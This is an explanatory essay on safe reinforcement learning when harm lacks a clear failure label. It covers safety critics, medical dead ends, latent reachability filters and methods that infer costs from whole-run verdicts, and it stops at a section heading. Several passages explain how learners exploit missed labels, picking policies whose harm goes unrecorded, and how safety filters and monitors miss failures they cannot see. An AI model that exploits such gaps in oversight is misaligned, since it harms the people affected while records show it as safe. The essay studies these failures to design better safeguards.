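# Safety learning when harm has no labelled terminal failure state

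## What a failure label assumes, and how harm can lack one

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine acts, receives a number measuring how well it did, and over many attempts shifts towards behaviour that scores higher. Safe reinforcement learning deals with machines that can do damage in the process. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, define its goal as maximising performance while satisfying safety constraints during both training and deployment.

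A learner can respect a constraint only if its data shows when it broke one. Usually the data includes a failure label, which marks a state, a step or a whole run as a failure. For example, when a walking robot falls, the simulator marks the fall and the run ends. Much real harm has no such moment to mark. It builds up slowly, appears years later, stays inside a part that still works, or causes disagreement among the people whose job is to judge it.

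### States, actions, policies and runs

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, describes an office robot that collects empty drink cans. The robot's state is its battery charge, either high or low. Its actions are to search for cans, wait for someone to bring one or, when the charge is low, return to base and recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. If the robot searches on a low battery, it may run flat and need rescuing, which gives a reward of −3. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. One simple policy is to search when the charge is high and recharge when it is low. A run is the sequence of states, actions and rewards that results from following a policy.

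A Markov decision process (MDP) is the general form of this problem. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, the probability P(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward r(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The learner looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The textbook treats this as a requirement that the state include everything about the past that affects the future. Slow damage makes this requirement hard to meet. If the robot's arm is wearing out and the state lists only battery charge, the model cannot represent the wear.

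In the can-collecting problem a flat battery is just a price, and a learner will pay it whenever the extra cans are worth more. The constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) takes safety out of that trade by adding a cost c(s, a), a number given to each step that measures how unsafe it was. The problem becomes:

maximise E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ] subject to E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ b

Here E is the average over the runs that a policy produces, and b is the limit on expected total cost. Kushwaha and colleagues call this the prevalent formalism of the field, and new work such as *SGPC* (2026) still starts from it. Low, Gong and Kumar (2026) point out in *TraCeS* that these methods typically assume the cost of every step and the limit are already known.

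Someone therefore has to write the cost function. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) gives the example of a chemical plant, where the cost is high whenever the temperature exceeds a set maximum and low or zero otherwise. A common choice is to assign a cost of 1 on entering a failure state and 0 everywhere else. Kushwaha and colleagues observe that the expected total cost is then essentially the (discounted) probability of failure. This holds only if failure happens at most once per run. For example, if one run in ten contains three flat batteries and the others contain none, the undiscounted expected cost is 0.3, while the probability of failure is 0.1.

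The limit also applies to an average. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a policy can stay within its budget in expectation and still take isolated unsafe actions. Designers who want no violations at all can make any violation send the system, with a heavy penalty, to a failure state it never leaves.

Both models so far let the learner see the true state, but the partially observed version (POMDP) does not. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) adds a set of possible observations and a function giving the probability of each observation after each action and resulting state. The learner keeps a belief state, which is a probability for every state the world might be in, and revises it after each step. In the paper's example, a robot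 moves along a corridor of four cells and can recognise only the goal, the third cell. It starts equally likely to be in any of the other cells, and each move succeeds nine times in ten. After two moves east with no sight of the goal, the probability that it is in the last cell has risen from 0.333 to 0.736, partly because not seeing the goal rules out the third cell.

Cassandra's *A Survey of POMDP Applications* applies the same mathematics to machinery. The hidden state is a machine's internal deterioration, and the observations are its output and inspection results, which are only probabilistically related to its internal condition.

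### Terminal and absorbing states

A terminal state is one where a run ends and recording stops. An absorbing state is one the system cannot leave. The standard notation merges them. Sutton and Barto's chapter represents the end of a run as an absorbing state that leads only to itself and yields zero reward forever, so that one formula covers both finite and endless runs. This convention simplifies the notation but describes harm incorrectly.

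Runs often end without lasting harm, as when a robot escapes from a maze. In pole-balancing, a standard exercise, a cart moves along a track to keep a hinged pole upright, and the pole returns to vertical after each fall. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes two versions. In the episodic version, each step without failure earns +1 and a fall ends the run. In the continuing version, each fall earns −1, every other step earns 0, and the run continues after each fall. If K steps pass before the fall, the discounted return is about −γ^(K−1). Both versions reward keeping the pole up for as long as possible. The pole and the fall are the same in both, so the modeller chooses whether the fall is terminal.

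A run can end for reasons outside the problem itself. Gymnasium's *Handling Time Limits*, a documentation page for a software library of training environments, distinguishes termination, where the run reaches a terminal state such as success or a fall, from truncation, where an outside condition such as a time limit cuts it off. The learner should add its estimate of what would have followed at a truncated step, but not at a terminal one. Older versions of the library gave a single "done" signal for both, and code that relied on it valued cut-off states as if nothing would have followed. If a learner makes the same mistake when estimating harm, it counts no further harm after a run that was stopped in the middle of slow damage.

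A run can continue after lasting harm. Exceeding a robot's torque limit even once can cause irreversible hardware damage, according to Kushwaha and colleagues, but an arm with a damaged gear may well keep working until the run ends. The damage is absorbing even though the run never reached a terminal state when it occurred.

### Four assumptions, and cases that break them

A failure label usually assumes four things about failure: it is discrete, so each step either is a failure or is not; it is observable when it happens; it is absorbing, meaning the system cannot leave the failed state; and those who judge it agree. A falling pole nearly meets all four, but its failure is not strictly absorbing because someone can pick the pole up again.

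A failure label treats failure as a discrete event, whereas bearings wear gradually. In *Constraint-Guided Learning of Data-driven Health Indicator Models*, Tefera, Van Baelen and colleagues (2025) use 17 recordings of bearings that engineers ran until they failed, under loads above the rated maximum so that the wear took hours instead of years. In these recordings, a bearing's useful life ends when its vibration exceeds 20g, twenty times the acceleration of gravity. The paper instead models condition as a number that declines gradually from 1 (healthy) to 0 (failed). Tefera and colleagues assume that the first tenth of each run is fully healthy and that rapid decline begins about 95% of the way through.

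*Remaining useful life prediction of rolling bearings* (2024) cites an objection to the 20g threshold from Wang, a runner-up in the competition that introduced these data. Wang argues that vibration of 20g already threatens the whole test rig, and that the task is reduced to guessing when a signal will first cross a threshold. The 2024 study sets different failure times, so two teams can disagree about when the same bearing failed. It also notes that vibration usually stays very stable until a bearing approaches failure and then changes drastically. The wear is therefore gradual, but vibration, the most convenient measure of it, changes almost in a single step.

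**Late harm** violates the assumption that a failure can be observed when it happens. Doctors prescribed diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic oestrogen, to pregnant women from 1940 to 1971 to prevent miscarriage. In 1971 researchers linked it to a rare cancer of the cervix and vagina in daughters whose mothers had taken it. The National Cancer Institute's *Diethylstilbestrol (DES) Exposure and Cancer* puts the daughters' risk of this cancer at about 40 times that of unexposed women, though only about 1 in 1,000 developed it, and the risk was still raised in their 40s and 50s. A treatment record that ended at the birth would not show this harm. Statisticians call such a record censored, because observation stops before the outcome could appear. The harm also fell on someone other than the patient. Decades later, medical records often cannot confirm that a given mother took the drug, so even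 a diagnosed cancer may not be traceable to the prescription.

A failure label assumes that harm can be observed when it happens, but some harm is hidden. On 17 April 2018, a fan blade broke in the left engine of Southwest Airlines Flight 1380. One passenger died and eight had minor injuries. The US accident investigator, the NTSB, traced the break to a fatigue crack in the blade's root. According to AVweb's *NTSB Issues Final Report On Southwest 1380 Accident*, the crack had probably started before an overhaul in 2012, when the standard dye-based inspection missed it. The damaged blade then worked on every flight for more than five years. The NTSB's *Left Engine Failure and Subsequent Depressurization* (2019) reports that later inspections confirmed 15 more cracked blades across several operators, for a total of 23.

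A failure label assumes that raters agree on what counts as failure. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists used a shared rubric to rate 360 chatbot replies about mental health. Their agreement scores ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below the usual minimum of 0.40, and they disagreed most about suicide and self-harm.

A failure label assumes that failure is absorbing, meaning that the system never leaves it. The can-collecting robot is a mild counterexample, because when its battery goes flat, someone rescues it and it sets off again fully charged. Blackouts are a more serious one. Kushwaha and colleagues report that power-grid models often treat a blackout as an absorbing failure state, yet Cassandra describes restoring electricity to as many people as possible as a decision problem, with remotely operated switches as the actions. In a model that ends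 at the blackout, a ten-minute outage is no different from a ten-day one, and a learner has no reason to shorten either.

A violation can be permanent in the accounting even when the harm is reversible. Low and colleagues assume that later actions cannot undo a violation. This is true of the limits they consider, because a running total of costs that are never negative can never fall. Suppose the office robot's battery is allowed to go flat twice per run. After the third time, that run has permanently broken its limit, even if the battery is full again and the robot is undamaged.

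| Assumption | Harm that breaks it | Kind of method that responds |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete | A bearing that wears gradually | Detection of gradual change without examples of failure |
| Observable when it happens | A cancer that appears years after a drug | Learning from delayed outcomes, or from early measurements that stand in for them |
| Observable when it happens | A crack inside a working fan blade | Estimation of a hidden state from indirect signs |
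| Absorbing | A flat battery or a blackout that people put right | Costs that continue through a run, or comparison with what would otherwise have happened |
| Agreed | A chatbot reply on which clinicians differ | Models that keep each judge's rating instead of one merged label |

### What a learner does with a missing label

When the cost is 1 at a labelled failure and 0 everywhere else, a step without a label adds 0 to the total, even if nobody knows whether it was harmful. Anything trained on the same labels also learns from these zeros, including a safety critic, which is a learned function that estimates the chance of future failure from a given state and action.

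Treating a missing failure label as proof of safety does little damage for a pole on a cart, because a fall would have been obvious and the lack of a label is good evidence that the pole stayed up. The evidence gets weaker as harm gets harder to see. Suppose a blade has a 10% chance of being cracked, and an inspection detects 60% of cracks and never raises a false alarm. After a clean inspection, the chance of a crack is about 4%. A belief state would carry that 4% forward to the next flight, but a failure label rounds it down to zero each time.

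Optimisation favours policies that cause unlabelled harm when doing so increases reward. Suppose one policy runs a factory machine within its rating, while another runs it hot, produces a tenth more, and wears out a bearing that will fail a month after the record closes. Both have a recorded cost of zero, so both satisfy the constraint, and the learner picks the hot one because its reward is higher. Tightening the limit does not help, because a cost of zero is allowed even when b is zero. More runs of the same length do not help either, because they also end before the bearing fails.

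Even when harm is labelled, it can count for little if it happens late. In a discounted constraint with γ = 0.99, a failure 500 steps after the start counts for less than 1% of what it would at the start.

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that AI safety work as a whole focuses too much on visible failures. They worry about failures that look like ordinary operation, are spread across several components, and accumulate over time. The paper is a perspective piece and doesn't estimate how common such failures are, so it supports only the claim that they are possible. They also argue that these failures weaken the people and institutions that would have caught them. If that is right, failure labels could become scarcer as the harm grows, and the training data would make safety appear to be improving.

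## Learning from a terminal failure state, and what goes wrong without it

A label that marks a robot's fall comes too late to prevent it, so the learner has to propagate that information back to states where a different action would still have kept the robot upright. Safety critics, dead-end discovery and reachability analysis all do this, and all depend on the failure label being right.

### Safety critics

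In *Learning to be Safe* (2020), Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues trained simulated robots in two phases. A robot first practised an easy task in a setting where failures did no harm, and a safety critic was trained during this practice. The robot then learned a harder task while the critic ruled out risky actions. The critic learned about safety only from the failure label I(s), which was 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Srinivasan and colleagues reasoned that people struggle to specify in advance what makes a robot fall, but can easily see that it has fallen. Every failure ended the run. The label must apply to a particular state, so a single label for a whole run would not fit the method.

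The critic estimates the risk Q(s, a) of taking action a in state s. Its training target is:

I(s) + (1 − I(s)) × γ × E[ Q(s′, a′) ]

Here s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and γ is a discount factor used only for safety. If s is a failure, the first term is 1 and the second is 0. Otherwise the first term is 0 and the target is the discounted average of the estimates one step later. Training repeatedly moves each estimate towards its target, so a fall raises the estimate for the step before it, then for the step before that, and so on back through the run.

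With γ = 1, Q would be the probability of ever failing. A smaller γ gives distant failures less weight, as it does in a discounted constraint. If γ = 0.9, the estimated risk from a certain fall 22 steps away is just under 10%, so a robot with a 10% risk limit would accept the action that leads to it. The estimate rises as the fall approaches, but that helps only if the robot can still avoid falling.

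The robot discards every action whose estimated risk exceeds the limit and chooses among the rest. If nothing is left, it takes the action with the lowest estimated risk. Srinivasan and colleagues trained the critic on the behaviour of this filtered policy because an action's risk depends on what the robot does afterwards. Data from an early, reckless policy would make even careful actions look dangerous.

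In one simulation, an agent with unsteady steps could cross a narrow bridge between two lava pits or take a longer way round. It took the bridge when its risk limit was 20% and the longer way when the limit was 5%. A four-legged robot that had practised at 0.3 metres per second with the critic fell about 5% of the time while learning to run at 0.4. Without the critic, it fell about three times as often. A simulated hand turning a cube dropped it least often with the critic, but became better at the task without it. Five years later, researchers were using this critic as a baseline.

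Srinivasan and colleagues also proved that the robot stays within its risk limit throughout the second phase, given four assumptions that they did not impose in the experiments. The critic must be exact, and the practice data must cover everything the robot later meets. Every safe state must offer an action that can lead to another safe state. Any action that can cause a failure must do so with a probability above the limit. Slow harm can violate this last condition. The proof does not cover an action that adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of a breakdown, yet a thousand such actions together carry a 63% chance of at least one breakdown.

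### Dead-end discovery

In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) call a state a dead end if a bad outcome will follow whatever anyone does next. For example, an intensive-care patient may be almost certain to survive the next four hours but certain to die within days, whatever the treatment. The researchers looked for such states in hospital records, along with the treatments that lead to them.

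The method gives a reward of −1 for entering a negative terminal state, such as death, and 0 for everything else, with no discounting. Each patient's total reward is therefore −1 if the patient dies and 0 if the patient recovers. Q(s, a) is the average total after treatment a in state s, so under any fixed way of treating patients, −Q(s, a) is the probability of death. The method learns Q assuming the best possible choices after that treatment, which makes −Q the minimum probability of death. If three patients in ten would die even with perfect care afterwards, Q is −0.3. At a dead end, Q is −1 for every treatment.

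Leaving out the discount matters because a dead end can last a long time. Fatemi and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid world. Once the agent enters a certain area, it moves towards a "death gate" on 70% of steps and stays put on the rest, whatever action it takes. Every cell in that area has a true value of −1, however far it is from the gate.

The method then limits the probability that a policy chooses each treatment to at most 1 + Q. Suppose a treatment has an 80% chance of leading to death or a dead end at the next step. Then −Q is at least 0.8, because it includes that 80% as well as any deaths that come by other routes. The limit 1 + Q is therefore at most 0.2, so the policy may choose the treatment no more than 20% of the time. Nobody has to list the dead ends beforehand, but a limit as high as 20% is lenient for such a dangerous treatment.

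Fatemi and colleagues applied the method to 19,611 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, 1,881 of whom died. The records held 44 measurements in four-hour blocks and 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and drugs that raise blood pressure. One neural network condensed each patient's history into a state, and a second estimated Q. A third, trained with a reward of +1 for recovery, provided a check. A red flag required an estimated chance of death of at least 25% from the second network and an estimated chance of recovery of at most 75% from the third.

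The paper's main finding was that 12% of treatments given to terminally ill patients reduced their chances of survival. The method flagged these treatments 24 hours before death, with a false-positive rate of 0.6%. It also identified 2.7% of the patients who died as being in a dead end up to 48 hours before death, with a false-positive rate of 0.2%. Its estimates showed deterioration 4 to 8 hours before clinicians intervened.

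The 12% figure comes from a model's assessment of past records. Fatemi and colleagues did not have clinicians review the flagged treatments, nor did they test the method on another hospital's data. The early warning came from the underlying estimates, which worsened 4 to 8 hours before the first flag appeared. A hospital that wanted to act that early would need a more sensitive threshold, which would produce more false alarms.

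Using death as a failure label still required a convention. Fatemi and colleagues labelled the last entry in a patient's record as the failure state if the patient died within 48 hours of it. That entry could come hours or days before biological death, and the label also covered patients whom staff had taken off life support or who had asked for treatment to stop. A patient who died on the third day after the last entry counted as a survivor. The paper recommends the method for fields where people can clearly identify negative outcomes, and intensive care is about as favourable a case as medicine offers.

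### Reachability

Reachability analysis, which comes from control engineering, measures how close a system will come to failure. It starts from a margin l(s), which is positive in safe states and negative in failures. The value of a state is:

V(s) = min{ l(s), maxₐ V(s′) }

A state's value is the lowest margin the system will reach from then on if the controller does its best. Suppose a car is 10 metres from a wall and needs 12 metres to stop. Its margin is 10, but its value is −2, because even the hardest braking leaves it 2 metres short. A negative value therefore means that failure is unavoidable, even if it hasn't happened yet, much as Q = −1 identifies a dead end.

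A safety filter uses V to supervise another controller. It allows that controller's action while the value of the predicted next state stays above a threshold, and otherwise substitutes the action that best avoids failure.

The classical method needs equations for how the system moves and a formula for the margin, and nobody can write these down for a bag of sweets about to spill. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) learned both from data in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*. Their system, called a latent safety filter, uses a world model, a neural network that compresses camera images into a list of numbers called a latent state, z, and predicts how z will change after each action. A second network, the failure classifier, learns the margin l(z) from images labelled safe or unsafe. Reinforcement learning then works out V(z) = min{ l(z),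 maxₐ V(z′) } on futures that the world model generates, so the training causes no new accidents.

The first test was a simulated car avoiding an obstacle, where the exact answer is known. The image-based filter kept the car safe in 240 of 250 runs that started from states where escape was possible. A filter with access to the car's true position kept it safe in 246.

In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It was allowed to touch and tilt the red blocks but not topple them. In one recorded sequence, the failure classifier marked only the last frame, step 28, as a failure, when the blocks had fallen. The value function was already negative at step 14, when they began to tip. Nakamura and colleagues compared the filter with a safety critic of the 2020 type over 50 starting positions, using the same world model and classifier for both.

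| Controller | Lifted the block safely | Toppled a red block | Did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Safety critic, 10% limit | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Safety critic, 5% limit | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The latent filter had 10 topplings and the looser critic had 14, but with only 50 runs each, the difference could be chance. The critic's sensitivity to its limit is much clearer, because tightening the limit prevented three topplings but left 35 runs unfinished.

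The team then tested the filter on a real robot arm with an open bag of Skittles. They recorded 1,300 sequences, including 150 demonstrations that spilled sweets, and labelled the visible failures by hand. A deliberately poor controller spilled sweets in 73.4% of 15 runs without the filter and 26.4% with it. In three of the four remaining failures only one sweet escaped, but the yes-or-no label treated these the same as an emptied bag.

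The practical version of V also includes a discount, which helps training converge but weakens warnings of distant failures. The target becomes (1 − γ) l(z) + γ min{ l(z), maxₐ V(z′) }. Suppose γ is 0.95 and the margin is 2 at every step until an unavoidable failure, where it drops to −1. Eight steps before the failure, V is slightly above zero, so a filter with a threshold of zero would treat the state as safe.

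### When the predicted future is wrong

A latent safety filter can prevent only the failures that its world model can predict. The Skittles filter worked on bags of a different colour but failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's, whose bags were stiffer. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, trained a world model on driving data that never showed the car entering a particular forbidden region. When they used the model to predict a drive into that region, the car in the prediction jumped to a safe place elsewhere. Reachability analysis on such predictions rates a dangerous action as safe.

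The proposed remedy, UNISafe, trains several networks to predict the next latent state and treats strong disagreement between them as a failure. It sets the disagreement threshold using held-out recordings from familiar conditions. In a simulated task, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without losing the top one. Across 1,000 starting positions, the unfiltered controller failed 41% of the time, compared with 30% with an ordinary latent filter and 20% with UNISafe. But UNISafe overrode the controller 37.7% of the time, compared with 7.2% for the ordinary filter, and left 8% of runs unfinished, compared with 1%.

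Seo and colleagues also tested a filter that learned only from successful runs and treated everything unfamiliar as a failure. It failed 28% of the time, about as often as the ordinary filter, which learned from labelled failures. In this task, a learner can learn without examples of failure, but someone still has to confirm which runs succeeded. If a run damaged a bearing and nobody noticed, it would enter the training data as a success.

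Disagreement is also an unreliable sign of error, because networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) put a slippery patch in the path of a simulated car. The patch raised the car's speed to one and a half times what the world model had learned, but UNISafe's disagreement score stayed below its threshold until the car crashed. Cao and Bansal's filter compares each predicted latent state with the one inferred from the next camera image. When recent errors are larger, it checks a wider range of possible states and acts on the lowest V in that range.

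Cao and Bansal tested this in 480 runs on a real arm that tossed a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the world model received delayed images, their filter rescued twice as many failing throws as the best competing filter. In a simulated task with a vase, UNISafe had the fewest failures under changed conditions, but it often stalled the arm. Their filter reacts to errors only after they appear in the observations, and damage inside a working part may never appear there.

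### Failures the camera does not show

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, gave a robot correct failure labels but a colour camera that could barely detect the failure. The robot held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72°C. An infrared camera supplied the labels. A filter that used both infrared and colour images lifted the pan in time in all 20 trials, while one that used colour images alone failed 85% of the time.

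Overall accuracy would have hidden the problem because most images were safe. A simple classifier correctly judged from a colour image whether the wax was too hot 87% of the time, but the average of its accuracy on safe images and its accuracy on unsafe images was only 63%. Kim and colleagues estimated that colour images removed about 22% of the uncertainty about overheating, compared with 80% for infrared.

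In the second task, a robot tilted an opaque bottle that might contain rice. The camera could show a spill once it happened, but a full bottle looked the same as an empty one. Using colour images alone, the world model predicted less than a 20% chance of a spill for over half of the movements that caused one. With a touch sensor added, it made that mistake only once in 50 trials. Training with the extra sensor and then running on colour images alone also improved safety, but made the robot more cautious.

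Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, calculate how cautious a filter must be with a given latent state. They group similar latent states and actions into cells. If a cell contains nine safe examples and one unsafe one, a filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse all ten to avoid the unsafe one. The overlap is the share of safe examples that lie in such mixed cells. Mootz and colleagues prove that a filter of this kind must refuse at least that share of safe actions if it accepts no unsafe action in the data.

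They used the overlap to compare three ways to use safety labels: adding a classifier to a finished world model, including the labels in the world model's own training, and training a separate image encoder only on the labels. In a visual navigation task, the separate encoder had the lowest overlap, and its filter blocked the fewest safe actions and let the robot reach the most goals. A separate encoder can recover details that the world model discarded, as long as the camera captured them.

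### Changing the failure set at run time

All these filters use a definition of failure that is fixed during training. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets a user change that definition while the robot is running, by supplying an image of what to avoid. The paper's robot arm swept small objects across a table, a task where one user might want a corner kept clear and another might want everything swept into it.

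AnySafe replaces the yes-or-no classifier with a score for how closely the current latent state resembles the user's image. During training, any recorded image can serve as the failure, so the value function learns to take the forbidden image as an input. Similarity between raw latent states worked poorly, so AnySafe trains another network to make the score reflect distances between objects. In a car simulation, this raised accuracy, averaged over safe and unsafe states, from 75.5% to 94.2%. A calibrated threshold sets how close the robot may come to the forbidden situation.

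In the same simulation, AnySafe kept the car safe from 92.4% of starting states, compared with 90.8% for a latent filter trained on one fixed obstacle. On the real table, the team chose a forbidden region between two regions that each had their own fixed filters. AnySafe detected the danger there, but none of the fixed filters did.

Each user can supply a different image of failure, so users don't all have to agree on what failure is before training begins. The failure must still be visible in a single image, as sweets in the wrong corner are, which rules out harms such as a month of overwork or a crack inside a fan blade. Agrawal and colleagues also limit their claims to images like those the world model saw in training, and their similarity score needed detailed labels of object positions.

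### What a missed label does to the numbers

Suppose an action causes a failure 20% of the time, but only one failure in four is labelled. There is no discounting, and a missed failure cannot be detected later. In 1,000 attempts, 200 fail. Fifty of these are labelled and give the safety critic a target of 1. The other 150 give a target of 0, as do the 800 attempts that went well. Training minimises the squared difference between estimate and target, so the critic learns the average target, which is 50 in 1,000, or a 5% risk. A 10% risk limit then allows the action when it should block it.

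If p is the true risk and d is the share of failures that get a label, the critic learns to estimate the risk as p × d. When d is one quarter, a 10% limit on estimated risk allows actions with a true risk of up to 40%. More data of the same kind only brings the estimate closer to p × d.

A designer who knew d could divide the estimates by it, or tighten the limit to 2.5%. But d is hard to know, because measuring it means finding the failures that everyone missed. It can also differ between actions. Suppose a second action fails 8% of the time and every one of its failures gets a label. The critic's estimate will be higher for this action than for the one that fails 20% of the time, so a robot that picks the action with the lowest estimate will pick the more dangerous one.

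Repeated chances to detect each failure would fix much of this. If the failure persisted and each further step gave a new one-in-four chance of noticing it, people would have labelled about 90% of failures after eight chances, and the critic's estimate would rise to 18%. A fallen robot gives people these repeated chances because it stays on the floor.

The same error occurs in dead-end discovery, because an unrecorded death adds 0 to the total instead of −1. In the example, Q becomes −0.05 instead of −0.2, so a policy may choose the treatment up to 95% of the time instead of 80%. If the records included only one death in four, a true dead end would have a value of −0.25 instead of −1. It would only just reach the red-flag threshold from the sepsis study, even though no patient in that state could survive.

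Reachability can tolerate missed labels better, because its classifier learns which side of a boundary an image belongs on rather than how often an action fails. Nakamura and colleagues average the training error over safe and unsafe images separately. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 images show a spill, and annotators miss 750 of them at random. The unsafe group then contains only spills, while spills make up about 8% of the safe group (750 of 9,750 images). If all spills look alike, the unsafe group has far more influence on how the classifier treats them, so the classifier still learns to give them a negative margin.

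If annotators systematically overlook spills behind the bag, by contrast, they put every image of one in the safe group. The classifier then learns a positive margin for those images, V inherits that margin, and the filter does not intervene.

Statistical calibration does not catch this error either. Mootz and colleagues set the filter's threshold using labelled failures held back from training, so that the probability of missing a new failure does not exceed a chosen limit. This guarantee assumes that future failures resemble the labelled ones, so it does not cover a kind of failure that nobody labels. It also requires at least 99 held-out failures to keep the miss rate to 1%.

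### What happens after the first failure

Even with correct labels, the safety critic's estimate does not account for further harm after a failure. Its target multiplies everything that comes after state s by (1 − I(s)), so when I(s) is 1, the target is 1 whatever happens next. A robot that drops one cup gets the same estimate as one that drops ten. Every action in the failed state also gets the same estimate, so the critic gives the robot no reason to stop moving. The robot could not learn to stop from the training data either, because Srinivasan and colleagues restart the simulation at each failure. A CMDP whose run continued after a failure would at least count all ten cups.

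Reachability discards different information. Seo and colleagues explain that taking the minimum over time makes the value function remember safety-critical events, but it remembers only the worst one. Take two plans whose margins over the next five steps are:

- 2, −1, 2, 2, 2
- 2, −1, −1, −1, −1

A plan that recovers immediately from failure and a plan that never recovers both have a value of −1. If the first plan's low point were −1.1, it would score worse than the second. Ten separate failures at −1 also score the same as one.

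V depends only on the present and future, so it can rise again once the system has recovered, and the filter then returns control. But when the controller is choosing a plan, the min in V prevents a later recovery from raising that plan's value. If some harm is already unavoidable, V cannot distinguish a plan that repairs the harm quickly from one that leaves it in place.

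## Working out step-by-step costs from a verdict on a whole run

A supervisor can often tell that a run went badly without being able to score each step. Low and colleagues give the example of a car that leaves its lane. A sensor can measure how long the car was out of lane, but two seconds may be sensible at low speed around a pothole and reckless at high speed on a clear road. A fixed cost per second out of lane would be wrong in one of these cases, while a person watching the whole drive could judge both.

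The safety critic cannot learn directly from a verdict on a whole run. The learner first has to work out which earlier steps brought about the verdict, which is a credit assignment problem. It can tell almost nothing about this from one rejected run of 1,000 steps. Over many runs, though, some steps appear mostly in rejected runs while others appear equally often in rejected and accepted runs, and the learner can use that difference to give each step a cost. It can then apply ordinary methods for solving a CMDP.

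### Copying the verdict onto every step

*Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) proposed an early method of this kind, called RLSF. After an evaluator watches a run, the method cuts it into segments, and the evaluator marks as unsafe any segment with at least one unsafe step.

RLSF learns from these marks by copying each segment's verdict onto every step in it and training an ordinary classifier on the copies. The more obvious method is to estimate the probability that each step is safe and multiply the estimates to get the probability for the segment, but training this way is unstable over long segments because the product gets close to zero. A thousand steps that are each 99% likely to be safe give a product of about 0.00004. With RLSF's copied labels, if the evaluator makes no mistakes, an unsafe step is always labelled "unsafe", while a safe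 step can get different labels in different segments, depending on whether the other steps were safe.

With enough data, the classifier's estimate for a step becomes the share of its appearances that were in safe segments. RLSF gives the step a cost of 1 if that share is below one half, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a car passes a harmless junction in 100 segments, and in 70 of them it hits something further on. The junction's share is 0.3, so it gets a cost of 1. Chirra and colleagues prove that errors of this kind can only raise the estimated total, so a policy that keeps the inferred costs within the limit also keeps the true costs within it. Shorter segments should make these errors rarer, but only single-step segments are guaranteed to remove them.

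The proof depends on correct verdicts. If evaluators overlook the harm in 40% of the segments that contain a certain unsafe step, the step's share is 0.4 and it still gets a cost of 1. If they overlook it in 60%, the cost drops to 0. RLSF therefore assigns a cost to an unsafe step only when evaluators notice the harm in most of the segments that contain it.

In the experiments, a script with access to the true costs gave the verdicts. On 7 of 11 benchmark tasks, RLSF came within about 80% of the best run of a method that knew the true costs. But Chirra and colleagues used whole-run verdicts only on tasks where a single unsafe step broke the limit. On the four tasks that allowed some unsafe steps, the script labelled every step, because the robot touched small obstacles too briefly for coarser feedback to help. It also labelled every step in a driving simulator, where an untrained driver was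 so unsafe that any long segment would have been marked unsafe, with no safe segments for comparison.

RLSF also requires its user to know the cost limit in advance. Two of the benchmark tasks had a limit of 40, so the user would have to know that 40 unsafe steps are tolerable before anyone has defined which steps are unsafe.

### Writing the chance of no violation as a product

TraCeS, the method of Low and colleagues, needs neither the costs nor the limit. Each label records whether a violation has happened by a given step of the run. A recurrent neural network processes the run step by step, keeping a running summary and outputting a factor between 0 and 1 at each step. The product of the factors so far is the estimated probability that no violation has happened yet. Training adjusts the factors until the products match the labels.

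A factor near 1 means the step hardly changed the estimate, and a low factor means the estimate fell sharply at that step. Steps that are common in accepted runs get factors near 1 even when they also occur in rejected runs, so the harmless junction would probably not be blamed here.

TraCeS then takes minus the natural logarithm of each factor as the step's cost. Logarithms turn a product into a sum, which is the form a CMDP requires. Take a run of three steps:

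| Step | Factor | Chance of no violation so far | Cost of the step | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.990 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.941 | 0.051 | 0.061 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.564 | 0.511 | 0.572 |

The designer still has to choose what share of runs should be acceptable. For 90%, the limit on average total cost is −log 0.9, or about 0.105. The first two steps together stay within this limit, but the third raises the run's total cost to more than five times the limit. A target of 90% has the same meaning in any task, whereas a cost limit of 40 can't be interpreted until the costs are defined.

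The cost limit is stricter than the 90% target, because the average of the logarithms of a set of numbers is never higher than the logarithm of the numbers' average. Suppose the network gives nine runs a probability of 1 and a tenth run a probability of 0.01. The average probability is 0.901, which meets the target, but the average cost is 0.46, more than four times the limit, so the learner would still have to change its policy. Low and colleagues cap the cost of a single step at 7. If the network were certain about every violation and assigned its whole cost to one step, a limit of 0.105 would allow violations in only 1.5% of runs.

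### What TraCeS achieved, and with which labels

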